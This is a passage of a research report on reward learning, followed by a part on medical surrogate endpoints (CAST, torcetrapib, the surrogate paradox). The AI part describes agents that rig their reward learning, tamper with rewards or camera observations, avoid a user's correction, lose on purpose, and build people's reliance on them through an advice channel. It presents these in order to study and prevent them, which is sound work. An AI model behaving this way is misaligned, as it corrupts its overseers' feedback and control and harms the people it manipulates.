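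If the answer is "swimming", the agent expects a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 from providing swimming. If the answer is "music", it expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from providing music. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so it is worth 5.6. The leading question gets "swimming" 95% of the time, so it appears to be worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 7.76.

| What the agent does before choosing | Expects | Gets on average |
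|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and provides swimming | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Asks neutrally | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Asks the leading question | 7.76 | 4.85 |

The agent asks the leading question and does worse than if it had asked nothing. Before asking, it gives swimming a probability of 0.5 but expects that probability to average 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 afterwards. This is a mistake, because a consistent Bayesian can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. If it expected such a change, it would already have made it.

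### Learning that an agent cannot rig or influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this observation into a formal condition. In their framework, a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each complete history, and a learning process $\rho$ specifies the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ of each reward function after each complete history. The average reward function after history $h$ is

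$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The process is **unriggable** if, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, e_\rho(h) \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

The swimming agent's process is riggable, since the expected weight on swimming is 0.5 under one way of asking and 0.77 under the other.

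A stronger condition is that the process is **uninfluenceable**. This means that the environment $\mu$, which the agent doesn't choose, determines the probabilities of the reward functions through some fixed rule $\eta$. The agent learns about reward functions only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\, P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10, and being a doctor earns 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say:

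| What the parents would say | Type of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But suppose, as in the last row, that the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. For the process to be uninfluenceable, the rule $\eta$ would have to give "banker" a probability of 1 in this environment, to match what the child learns from the mother, and also 0, to match what it learns from the father, which is impossible.

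A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. Yet under each reward function, asking the father is better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward in this way.

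Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

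They also trained agents on the career problem in a small grid, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They treated the mother's answer as correct and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking either and went for the banker's money. It still gave the two careers equal weight, so it valued this at 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45.

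Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward function by a counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximize the reward function that *would have been* written if nobody had turned it on. The drawback is that people may have to give up modifying the process while it runs, since Armstrong and colleagues think a process that allows this will almost certainly be riggable.

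### Which arrows create an incentive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the effects along it may be zero.

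When people can update an agent's reward function, the diagram contains two kinds of path:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the first. The second may give the agent a reason to tamper with the reward function, directly or through the feedback that trains it.

Their running example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. A visit to the user corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Several other designs change the paths:

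| What the agent maximizes | Incentive that may remain | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward by its current reward function, allowing for later changes to that function | To preserve the current function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| The same, but planning as if its reward function will never change | None to influence the function | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
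| The intended reward function, which it infers from feedback | To make the feedback more informative | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds |
| The reward function it would have had if it had followed a safe policy | To learn more about that function | Gathers diamonds |

For the agent in the first row, a path runs from its action to the future reward function, then to its own later actions, and then to reward. The agent in the second row plans as if that path did not exist. In the last two designs, feedback affects reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent can benefit from feedback only as information.

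For the agent that infers the intended function, this result holds only if feedback does not affect the world directly, carries no information about how the world changes, and does not enter the reward. For example, if a teacher's report also determines a school's budget, an agent that values what the money buys has a reason to obtain a favourable report, even if it learns nothing from the report.

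Agents can also tamper with the observations a reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures still believes the goal area is empty. But the designer then needs a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly.

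### Can a correct model of reports remove the incentive?

An optimistic reply is that an agent with a correct model of how reports are produced will recognize that manipulated reports are uninformative, so it will gain nothing by producing them. This is true of the agent at the school. If it knows that the leading question gets the answer "swimming" 95% of the time whichever activity is better, the answer leaves its probability that swimming is better at 0.5. The leading question is then worth 5, the same as asking nothing, so the agent asks the neutral question, which is worth 5.6.

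The reply holds more generally if the agent uses one joint model both to predict reports and to interpret them, and if its actions don't affect which utility function is correct. For every policy,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, P(U \mid h) = P(U)$$

so the agent can't expect to shift its beliefs towards the easier utility function. If the model is also accurate, those beliefs are right to rely on.

The model must specify the probability of each report under each utility function and each action, $P(y \mid U, a)$. These probabilities must reflect how the action affects the reporter's mood, incentives, and what the reporter can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an observation-interfering action as one that leaves a person with a less informative signal about the state than another available action would. If an agent hides error messages and its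 model omits how this affects reports, it will mistake the absence of complaints for satisfaction.

Suppose the agent at the school understands leading questions, but its model omits the effect of letting the teacher watch a cheerful swimming session beforehand. After such a visit, teachers answer "swimming" 90% of the time whichever activity is better. The result depends on how the agent uses its model:

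- If it learns to predict the 90% separately but still treats the answers as 80% reliable, it expects 7.52 from arranging a visit and gets 4.70. It has a new reason to manipulate teachers.
- If it uses the same faulty model for prediction and interpretation, it expects 5.60 with or without the visit. It has no reason to arrange one, but if a visit happens anyway, it gets 4.70.
- If its model lets visits change which activity is better but not how teachers answer, then after enough visits it becomes almost certain that they make swimming better at every school. It expects about 10 from a visit and gets 5.

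So the agent can be wrong about value without having any incentive to manipulate reports, and removing the incentive doesn't correct the error.

One possible safeguard is to check the agent's two sets of predictions against each other. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function and can take only actions that satisfy a constraint on its beliefs, so nobody has to list the forbidden forms of tampering. A similar check could catch the visit, because the agent's beliefs about value imply that half the answers should be "swimming", but it predicts that 90% will be. Checking only that rate would miss an influence that reversed every answer, because half of them would still be "swimming". The agent would then expect 5.60 and get 1.40.

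### Why reports alone cannot supply the model

The agent might hope to learn $P(y \mid U, a)$ by experimenting with different ways of asking. But two quite different models can predict the same answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Better activity | Swimming at half the schools, music at the rest | Swimming at every school |
| Neutral question | Teachers name the better activity 80% of the time | Teachers name their school's traditional activity 80% of the time; the tradition is swimming at half the schools and music at the rest |
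| Leading question | Teachers say "swimming" 95% of the time, whichever is better | Teachers set tradition aside and name the better activity 95% of the time |

If teachers otherwise answer independently, the models predict the same answers to every combination of questions at every school, so asking more teachers or choosing the questions by coin toss would not help tell them apart. But an agent that follows the neutral answers gets 5.6 on average under model A and 5 under model B, where it could have got 10 by always providing swimming.

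Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about agents that infer the intended reward function. The agent observes neither that function nor the reward it gives, so the designer has to specify how feedback depends on the function. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that without some assumption about how reward can be corrupted, no agent can do well in the worst case. For example, a robot that gets a high reward in the shower may suspect that the reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one.

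The counterfactual design needs less, because an agent can learn from data what teachers *would* say if it asked neutrally, provided the way they form their answers is stable. But the designer still has to decide to trust the neutral answer, which is right under model A and wrong under model B. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows how much an agent must know in advance to infer a person's values from feedback. In its model, a person sees part of what an AI did, forms beliefs about the features of that behavior, and gives feedback equal to the sum of the believed features, weighted by importance. If the agent knows everything about this process except the weights, it can infer the person's values up to an ambiguity that the paper characterizes. For example,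 if a parent always believes that pupils' learning and enjoyment are equal, feedback reveals only the sum of the two weights. The ambiguity disappears if the parent's beliefs vary enough to distinguish the two weights.

### Reporters who change

An accurate model of a person can also go out of date, possibly because of the agent's own actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour assumed a fixed human policy, and studies people who are still learning how to act. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the preferences themselves to change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the assistant acts, so the assistant cannot change them.

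If an agent can change what people value, one of the optimistic reply's assumptions fails. A teacher who watches the swimming may come to see real benefits in it, and a favourable report would then be accurate. Whether the agent should count this as success is a question about value, and it can't be settled by any model of reporting. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment in such cases and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

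*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which influence builds up gradually. Left alone, a person chooses a hard task worth 1 over an easy task worth 0 in every round. An adviser earns approval for its messages, plus a bonus that grows with the person's reliance on it. A check at deployment finds that the person ignores the adviser, and each later message is acceptable by itself. But a patient adviser accepts a short-term loss to build reliance. If it values the next round's approval at 0.9 of this round's, it keeps building reliance until it reaches 8/9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person's guaranteed value per round then falls from 1 to 1/9. Without the bonus, the adviser has no reason to build reliance.

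Designers can reduce such incentives by limiting how far ahead the agent optimizes. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximize only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent then gains nothing by influencing someone over many steps to get better ratings later. It can still mislead the overseer within a single step, which the paper treats as the easier problem.

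Another method, which *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) calls decoupled approval, asks for feedback on a separately sampled action instead of the one the agent takes. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 2 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever rating comes next. If the agent asks about the action it just took, tampering gets a 5 and honesty gets a 2. If it asks about an independently sampled action, tampering inflates both actions' ratings equally often, so the honest action's average rating stays 2 points higher.

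The method gives less protection if tampering inflates only its own rating. If the agent tampers in a fraction $p$ of cases, the average rating for tampering is $5p$, which is below 2 only if $p < 0.4$.

Even an agent with an accurate model may want to influence people so that they reveal more. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal more about their goals. At the school, a question that got the right answer 95% of the time would be worth 6.65, which is 1.05 more than the neutral question. If the agent could get such answers only by interrogating teachers for hours, it would do so unless its utility functions or its designers accounted for the harm to the teachers.

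## Medical treatments that improved an indicator but not the outcome

Parents' reports about a school are much easier to influence than a count of deaths. Medicine is therefore a good place to test how badly an indicator can mislead people who act on it. In a randomized trial, researchers assign a drug at random and measure both the indicator and the outcome, so they can see how the drug affected each. Here value is survival, or living without a heart attack or stroke, and the indicator is something a clinic can measure much sooner.

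Trials that count deaths often need thousands of patients and several years. To save time, researchers may use a surrogate endpoint, an indicator that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, for example, and cholesterol for heart attacks.

The trials behind the two failures below test one premise of the argument about averaging, that $E[V \mid do(a)]$ can be far from what the observed correlation suggests. The doctors had a mechanism in mind and ran the trials to check it, rather than acting on a posterior mean over a pool of correlations.

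### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths.

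*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients in the trial had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors first gave the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only responders entered the randomized comparison, so the drugs could improve the indicator in everyone in it.

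The trial stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
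|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The largest excess was in deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the treatment was meant to prevent. This was probably because the drugs can provoke lethal rhythms in a damaged heart, but the mechanism was still unknown when the final results appeared.

The trial also does not show whether the extra beats do any harm, because it measured only the total effect of the drugs, which combines the effect of suppressing the beats with whatever the drugs do by other routes. If the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, the other routes caused all of the 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients. The total would be the same if suppressing the beats saved two lives per 100 and the other routes caused nearly seven deaths.

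*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors have since extended the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study. This objection is fair and applies to any trial, because a trial estimates the effect of an action on the patients who took part, and applying that estimate to other patients requires assuming that the effect is similar for them.

### Torcetrapib

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. One kind, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), can deposit it in artery walls. People with more cholesterol in another kind, high-density lipoprotein (HDL), have fewer heart attacks, so HDL became known as "good cholesterol". A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP should therefore raise HDL and lower LDL, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib did both.

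*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports ILLUMINATE, a double-blind trial of 15,067 patients with heart disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin, which lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. The figures below come from an American College of Cardiology summary, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The first three changes are from the start of the trial to 12 months.

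| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| HDL cholesterol | +34.2 mg/dl | +0.5 mg/dl |
| LDL cholesterol | −21.5 mg/dl | +0.9 mg/dl |
| Systolic blood pressure | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Death from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
| Other deaths | 40 | 20 |

Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%, yet the risk of death was 58% higher than with atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). Pink Sheet (2006) reports that the monitoring board counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those taking atorvastatin alone at its review on 1 December 2006, and Pfizer announced the next day that it was ending development of the drug. Patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days, although it was planned to last about four and a half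 years.

### Two faults in one example

A drug can help less than expected because the indicator it improves affects the outcome less than the correlation suggests, or because the drug also does harm that doesn't depend on the indicator. A small model shows how these two effects add up.

Suppose that among untreated patients, each extra unit of the indicator $X$ goes with 0.6 more of the outcome $V$. Raising $X$ by one unit really adds only 0.2. The other 0.4 comes from a common cause, say general fitness, which raises both. A new drug raises $X$ by 1 but also has a direct effect of −0.5 on the outcome. The correlation predicts a gain of 0.6, whereas the drug's actual effect is

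$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.5 = -0.3$$

The prediction is off by 0.9, of which 0.4 comes from confounding by fitness and 0.5 from the side path. Somebody who knew the indicator's true effect but not the side path would still expect a gain of 0.2, and somebody who knew about the side path but trusted the correlation would expect a gain of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both would give patients a harmful drug.

As in CAST, a trial of this drug would show only the −0.3. Researchers need other evidence to find out how much each fault contributes, and they have a good deal of it for torcetrapib.

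### The side path

Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that the drug also raises blood pressure in rats. Rats have no CETP, so blocking CETP cannot cause this effect. The drug must be acting on something other than its intended target (an off-target effect).

Whether blood pressure explains the deaths is less clear. In ILLUMINATE, 0.9% of patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died, compared with 1.5% of the others. Nobody randomized patients to a large or small rise, so this comparison, which some commentators took as evidence against blood pressure as the cause, has the same weakness as any other observed correlation. A failing heart, for instance, might keep a patient's pressure down and also make death more likely.

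Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, looked for other ways torcetrapib might have caused harm, using stored blood taken from 494 of the trial's patients at the start and after three months. Of 986 proteins with usable measurements, 200 had changed in patients on torcetrapib. Many were related to inflammation and immunity, and eight to aldosterone. The team also calculated a previously validated risk score based on nine proteins. After three months, the score had risen by about one percentage point in the torcetrapib group relative to the other group, correctly indicating higher risk when HDL and LDL did not. However, the study covered only one drug, and the team did the analysis after the drug was known to be harmful. Several team members worked for the company that makes the protein test.

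In the preprint *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these protein changes could have caused harm. They set aside proteins that respond to blood fats, and used genetic data to estimate how 95 of the rest affect 19 health outcomes. By these estimates, 17 proteins affect at least one outcome. Six affect blood pressure, and for four of those, the change seen on torcetrapib would raise it, as happened in the trial. This is weak support, since chance alone would produce at least four matches out of six about a third of the time. The changes in two other proteins suggested a higher risk of diabetes, which the trial did not find.

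Brody and colleagues also cite earlier genetic analyses of CETP, which found none of torcetrapib's harms. Together with the rat results, these analyses are fairly strong evidence that the molecule had a harmful side path, though they don't identify it.

### Is HDL itself protective?

A harmful side path could hide a real benefit from HDL. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that this is implausible because the hidden benefit would have to be so large. By its reckoning, the rise in HDL should have cut deaths by 75% and the fall in LDL by 25%, so off-target effects would have had to add about 125% to cancel both and leave a 25% increase. (The 25% was in fact the increase in cardiovascular events; deaths rose by 58%.)

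The article adds percentages where multiplying risks would be more natural, but multiplying strengthens its argument. Cutting a risk by 75% and then by 25% leaves 19% of it. To raise that to 125% of the original risk, torcetrapib's off-target effect would have to multiply the risk by almost seven. This is a strong argument against HDL being as protective as the correlation suggests, but not against a smaller off-target effect. If raising HDL did nothing, the extra deaths would still need an explanation.

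Another drug, dalcetrapib, comes closer to changing HDL alone. It raised HDL by about 40% in its main trial, hardly lowered LDL and did not raise blood pressure. According to the meta-analysis *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the trial found no significant link between the higher HDL and cardiovascular events.

Keene, Price and colleagues, in *Effect on cardiovascular risk of high density lipoprotein targeted drug treatments*, combined 39 randomized trials with 117,411 patients. The trials covered niacin, fibrates and CETP inhibitors, which raise HDL in quite different ways. None of the three classes significantly reduced deaths:

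| Class of drug | Odds of death, relative to control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Niacin | 1.03 | 0.92 to 1.15 |
| Fibrates | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| CETP inhibitors | 1.16 | 0.93 to 1.44 |

Keene and colleagues concede that each drug class could have its own side effect that happens to cancel a benefit from raising HDL, but they find it simpler not to presume that raising HDL helps. That seems right, since a side effect could easily explain one failure, but three unrelated cancellations would be a coincidence. Niacin and fibrates did reduce non-fatal heart attacks in patients who were not taking statins, but these drugs also change other blood fats, so this is not much evidence that raising HDL helps.

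Researchers can also test an indicator's effect without a drug, using Mendelian randomization. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so a gene variant that raises HDL acts a little like a randomly assigned treatment. In the worked example, a variant that raised $X$ by 0.5 and did nothing else would raise $V$ by 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 gives the true effect of $X$ on $V$, 0.2 per unit, whereas comparing people by their level of $X$ gives 0.6.

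Genetic studies provide almost no evidence that HDL itself protects against heart disease. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reports that variants which change HDL alone show no association with heart disease caused by blocked arteries. Variants in the CETP gene that raise HDL are associated with less heart disease, but they also lower LDL. An analysis of 102,837 people found that the reduction in risk per unit of LDL was the same as for variants in three other genes that lower LDL, so the higher HDL explains little of the reduction. The researchers checked the effect on cardiovascular events in a further 189,539 people.

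The review's affiliations include NewAmsterdam Pharma, which has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing a CETP inhibitor designed to lower LDL. But Keene and colleagues cite a separate genome-wide study that also found many genes that affect HDL without affecting the rate of heart attacks.

Mendelian randomization assumes that there are no side paths, meaning that the variant affects the disease only through the indicator. It also estimates the effect of a lifelong difference, which may differ from the effect of a pill started at age 60. The genetic evidence here concerns the amount of cholesterol in HDL, but Keene and colleagues note that HDL particles come in subtypes that may work differently, so improving how they function could still help. In this report's causal graphs, HDL cholesterol looks mostly like a sibling of heart health, and torcetrapib also had a harmful side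 path.

### Lowering LDL with statins

LDL cholesterol was also an observed correlate of heart disease, and lowering it has improved outcomes. Trials have repeatedly found that statins reduce both cardiac events and deaths in people with and without existing heart disease. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that cardiovascular risk falls by roughly 22% for each mmol/L (38.67 mg/dl) reduction in LDL.

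Statins alone couldn't show that the LDL reduction was responsible, because they might protect the heart in some other way. The case is much stronger because different interventions agree:

| | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | Higher levels go with fewer cardiovascular events | Lower levels go with fewer cardiovascular events |
| Gene variants | Those that change HDL alone show no association with heart disease | Variants in four genes go with lower risk, by the same amount per unit of LDL |
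| Drugs | Three classes raised HDL without significantly reducing deaths | Several classes reduce risk roughly in proportion to the fall in LDL |

Even CETP inhibitors fit the pattern when researchers judge them by LDL. The REVEAL trial gave anacetrapib or placebo to 30,449 patients for a median of 4.1 years, and anacetrapib significantly reduced major coronary events. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes this to lower apolipoprotein B, a protein on LDL and related particles. Before the trial's results came out, Keene and colleagues calculated that events should fall by 75% to 95% if the changes in HDL and LDL had the effects implied by the observed correlations. Nurmohamed and colleagues report a 20% reduction in events over the trial's long-term follow-up.

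Doctors in the 1990s could not have told from correlations alone which of two credible indicators to act on.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The condition that does most of the work is that once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment should add no information about the outcome:

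$$P(V \mid X, A) = P(V \mid X)$$

Here $A$ is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the others. To see what this checks, we can write out the worked example in full. Let $C$ be fitness, and let $C$ and the two noise terms be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$X = C + A + \varepsilon_X \qquad V = 0.2X + 0.8C - 0.5A + \varepsilon_V$$

Assume normal distributions. In untreated patients, the best estimate of fitness is half of $X$, so $V$ averages $0.2x + 0.8 \times 0.5x = 0.6x$. On the drug, one unit of $X$ came from the drug, so the best estimate of fitness is half of $x - 1$. Putting the two groups together gives

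$$E[V \mid X = x, A] = 0.6x - 0.9A$$

Treated patients do 0.9 worse than untreated patients with the same reading, which violates Prentice's criterion. Within each group, patients with higher readings still do better, with the same slope of 0.6. A researcher who checked only that correlation within the trial would miss the drug's harm.

We can tell from the criterion that something is wrong, but not what it is. The 0.9 reflects both the side path and the fact that a treated patient needs less fitness to reach the same reading. If we remove the side path, the drug now adds 0.2 to the outcome, but the formula becomes $0.6x - 0.4A$ and the criterion still fails.

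The criterion can also hold by coincidence. If the drug had a direct *benefit* of 0.4, the two terms would cancel and leave $0.6x$ in both groups. The indicator would appear to be a perfect surrogate, and the drug would improve the outcome by the predicted 0.6. Another drug that raised $X$ by 1 but had no direct benefit would improve the outcome by only 0.2.

### The surrogate paradox

The worked example is a case of the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox by the signs of average causal effects. In the form most relevant here, a treatment raises the surrogate and raising the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paradox can therefore occur even when the surrogate has a causal effect on the outcome and is not merely correlated with it.

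It doesn't require a side path either. Suppose a drug acts on the outcome only through the indicator, but patients differ:

| Type of patient | Share | Drug raises X by | Effect on V of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 60% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second type | 40% | 0 | +2 |

On average the drug raises $X$ by 0.6, and raising $X$ by one unit in every patient would improve $V$ by an average of 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.5. But the drug raises $X$ only in the patients harmed by the increase, so its average effect on $V$ is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, the same loss as before. The first two averages are correct, but multiplying them gives a gain of 0.3, which is wrong because the drug raises $X$ in one group of patients and only the other group would benefit from a higher $X$.

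Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses three, which together guarantee that a benefit on the surrogate means a benefit on the outcome:

- Within each group, patients with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards.
- At every level of the surrogate, treated patients do better than untreated ones.

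The drug with the side path meets the first two conditions but fails the third by 0.9. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Without its side path, the drug would be beneficial but would still fail the third condition, by 0.4. Nobody can check the third condition for a new drug without outcome data from patients who took it, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

A treatment with good average results can also harm some patients. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) considers a surrogate and an outcome that each take two values. If the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, the treatment can harm a patient only through an effect that bypasses the surrogate. But a trial gives each patient one treatment, so it can't show directly who would have done better on the other.

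### Evidence from many trials

Because one trial cannot separate the routes, and correlations among patients include their common causes, statisticians prefer to compare whole trials. For each past trial $j$ they estimate $\alpha_j$, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and $\beta_j$, its effect on the outcome. They then fit a line:

$$\beta_j = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_j + \text{error}$$

If the trials lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome well. Checking this is called trial-level validation. Its advantage is that randomization makes fitness equally common in the two arms of each trial, so fitness can't produce a spurious treatment effect on either the surrogate or the outcome.

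Suppose that past drugs in the worked example had no side paths and raised $X$ by amounts between 0.5 and 2. Their trials lie on a line with slope 0.2, which is the right effect of the indicator. For the new drug, the different kinds of evidence then give:

| Basis for the prediction | Predicted effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation among untreated patients | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| Line through past trials | +0.2 | 0.5 |
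| Trial of the new drug that measures the outcome | −0.3 | 0, apart from chance |

The line removes the error due to fitness, but it leaves all of the error due to the side path because no past drug had that path.

The method gives a more realistic margin of error when past drugs varied somewhat in their side effects. If those effects had averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction for a new drug would be $0.2\alpha$, give or take about 0.2. A drug would have to raise the indicator by more than 1 before its predicted benefit was clearly above zero. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. But the margin of 0.2 assumes that the new drug's side effects resemble the old ones. A side effect of −0.5 would be five standard deviations from the mean, and the calculation would give it almost no probability.

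The drugs in past trials may also have all affected the outcome through the same route that bypasses $X$. If every earlier drug belonged to one class, and each added a direct benefit of 0.3 for every unit by which it raised $X$, the line would have a slope of 0.5. The line would predict outcomes very well for that class but overestimate the effect of a drug that raised $X$ in another way. Trials also differ in their patients, their length and the care they provide, and nobody assigns those differences at random. With few trials, the estimate of the slope may be very imprecise.

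Torcetrapib shows that a drug can improve a good surrogate and still worsen the outcome. It lowered LDL by 22.4 mg/dl (0.58 mmol/L) relative to the comparison group. At 22% fewer cardiovascular events per mmol/L, that predicts a reduction of about 13%, or somewhat less in so short a trial, since the benefit of lowering LDL grows with time. Instead, events rose by 25%. If lowering LDL had the predicted benefit, something else about the drug must have raised the risk by about 44% (1.25 divided by 0.87). Anacetrapib blocks the same protein and fits the LDL pattern well, so a particular molecule can be harmful even when its target is safe.

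Recent work tries to measure how easily such predictions fail. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) checks whether a surrogate learned from data still predicts the direction of the treatment's effect on the outcome when conditions differ from that data within a specified range. It also surveys related work, including a 2025 study of how far the assumptions linking one trial to the next must fail to produce the paradox. These methods are better than assuming that old trials perfectly predict new ones, but someone still has to decide how different the new drug might be. Before ILLUMINATE, few people would have chosen a range wide enough to include torcetrapib.

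The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction. It regards a surrogate as validated if there is a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that effects on the surrogate predict a specific benefit. It can grant ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate alone, such as LDL cholesterol. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval for a serious disease, but the company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Since 2022 the agency has been able to require that trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Approval based on a surrogate therefore still assumes that the new drug has no serious effects that bypass the surrogate, and the later trial tests that assumption.

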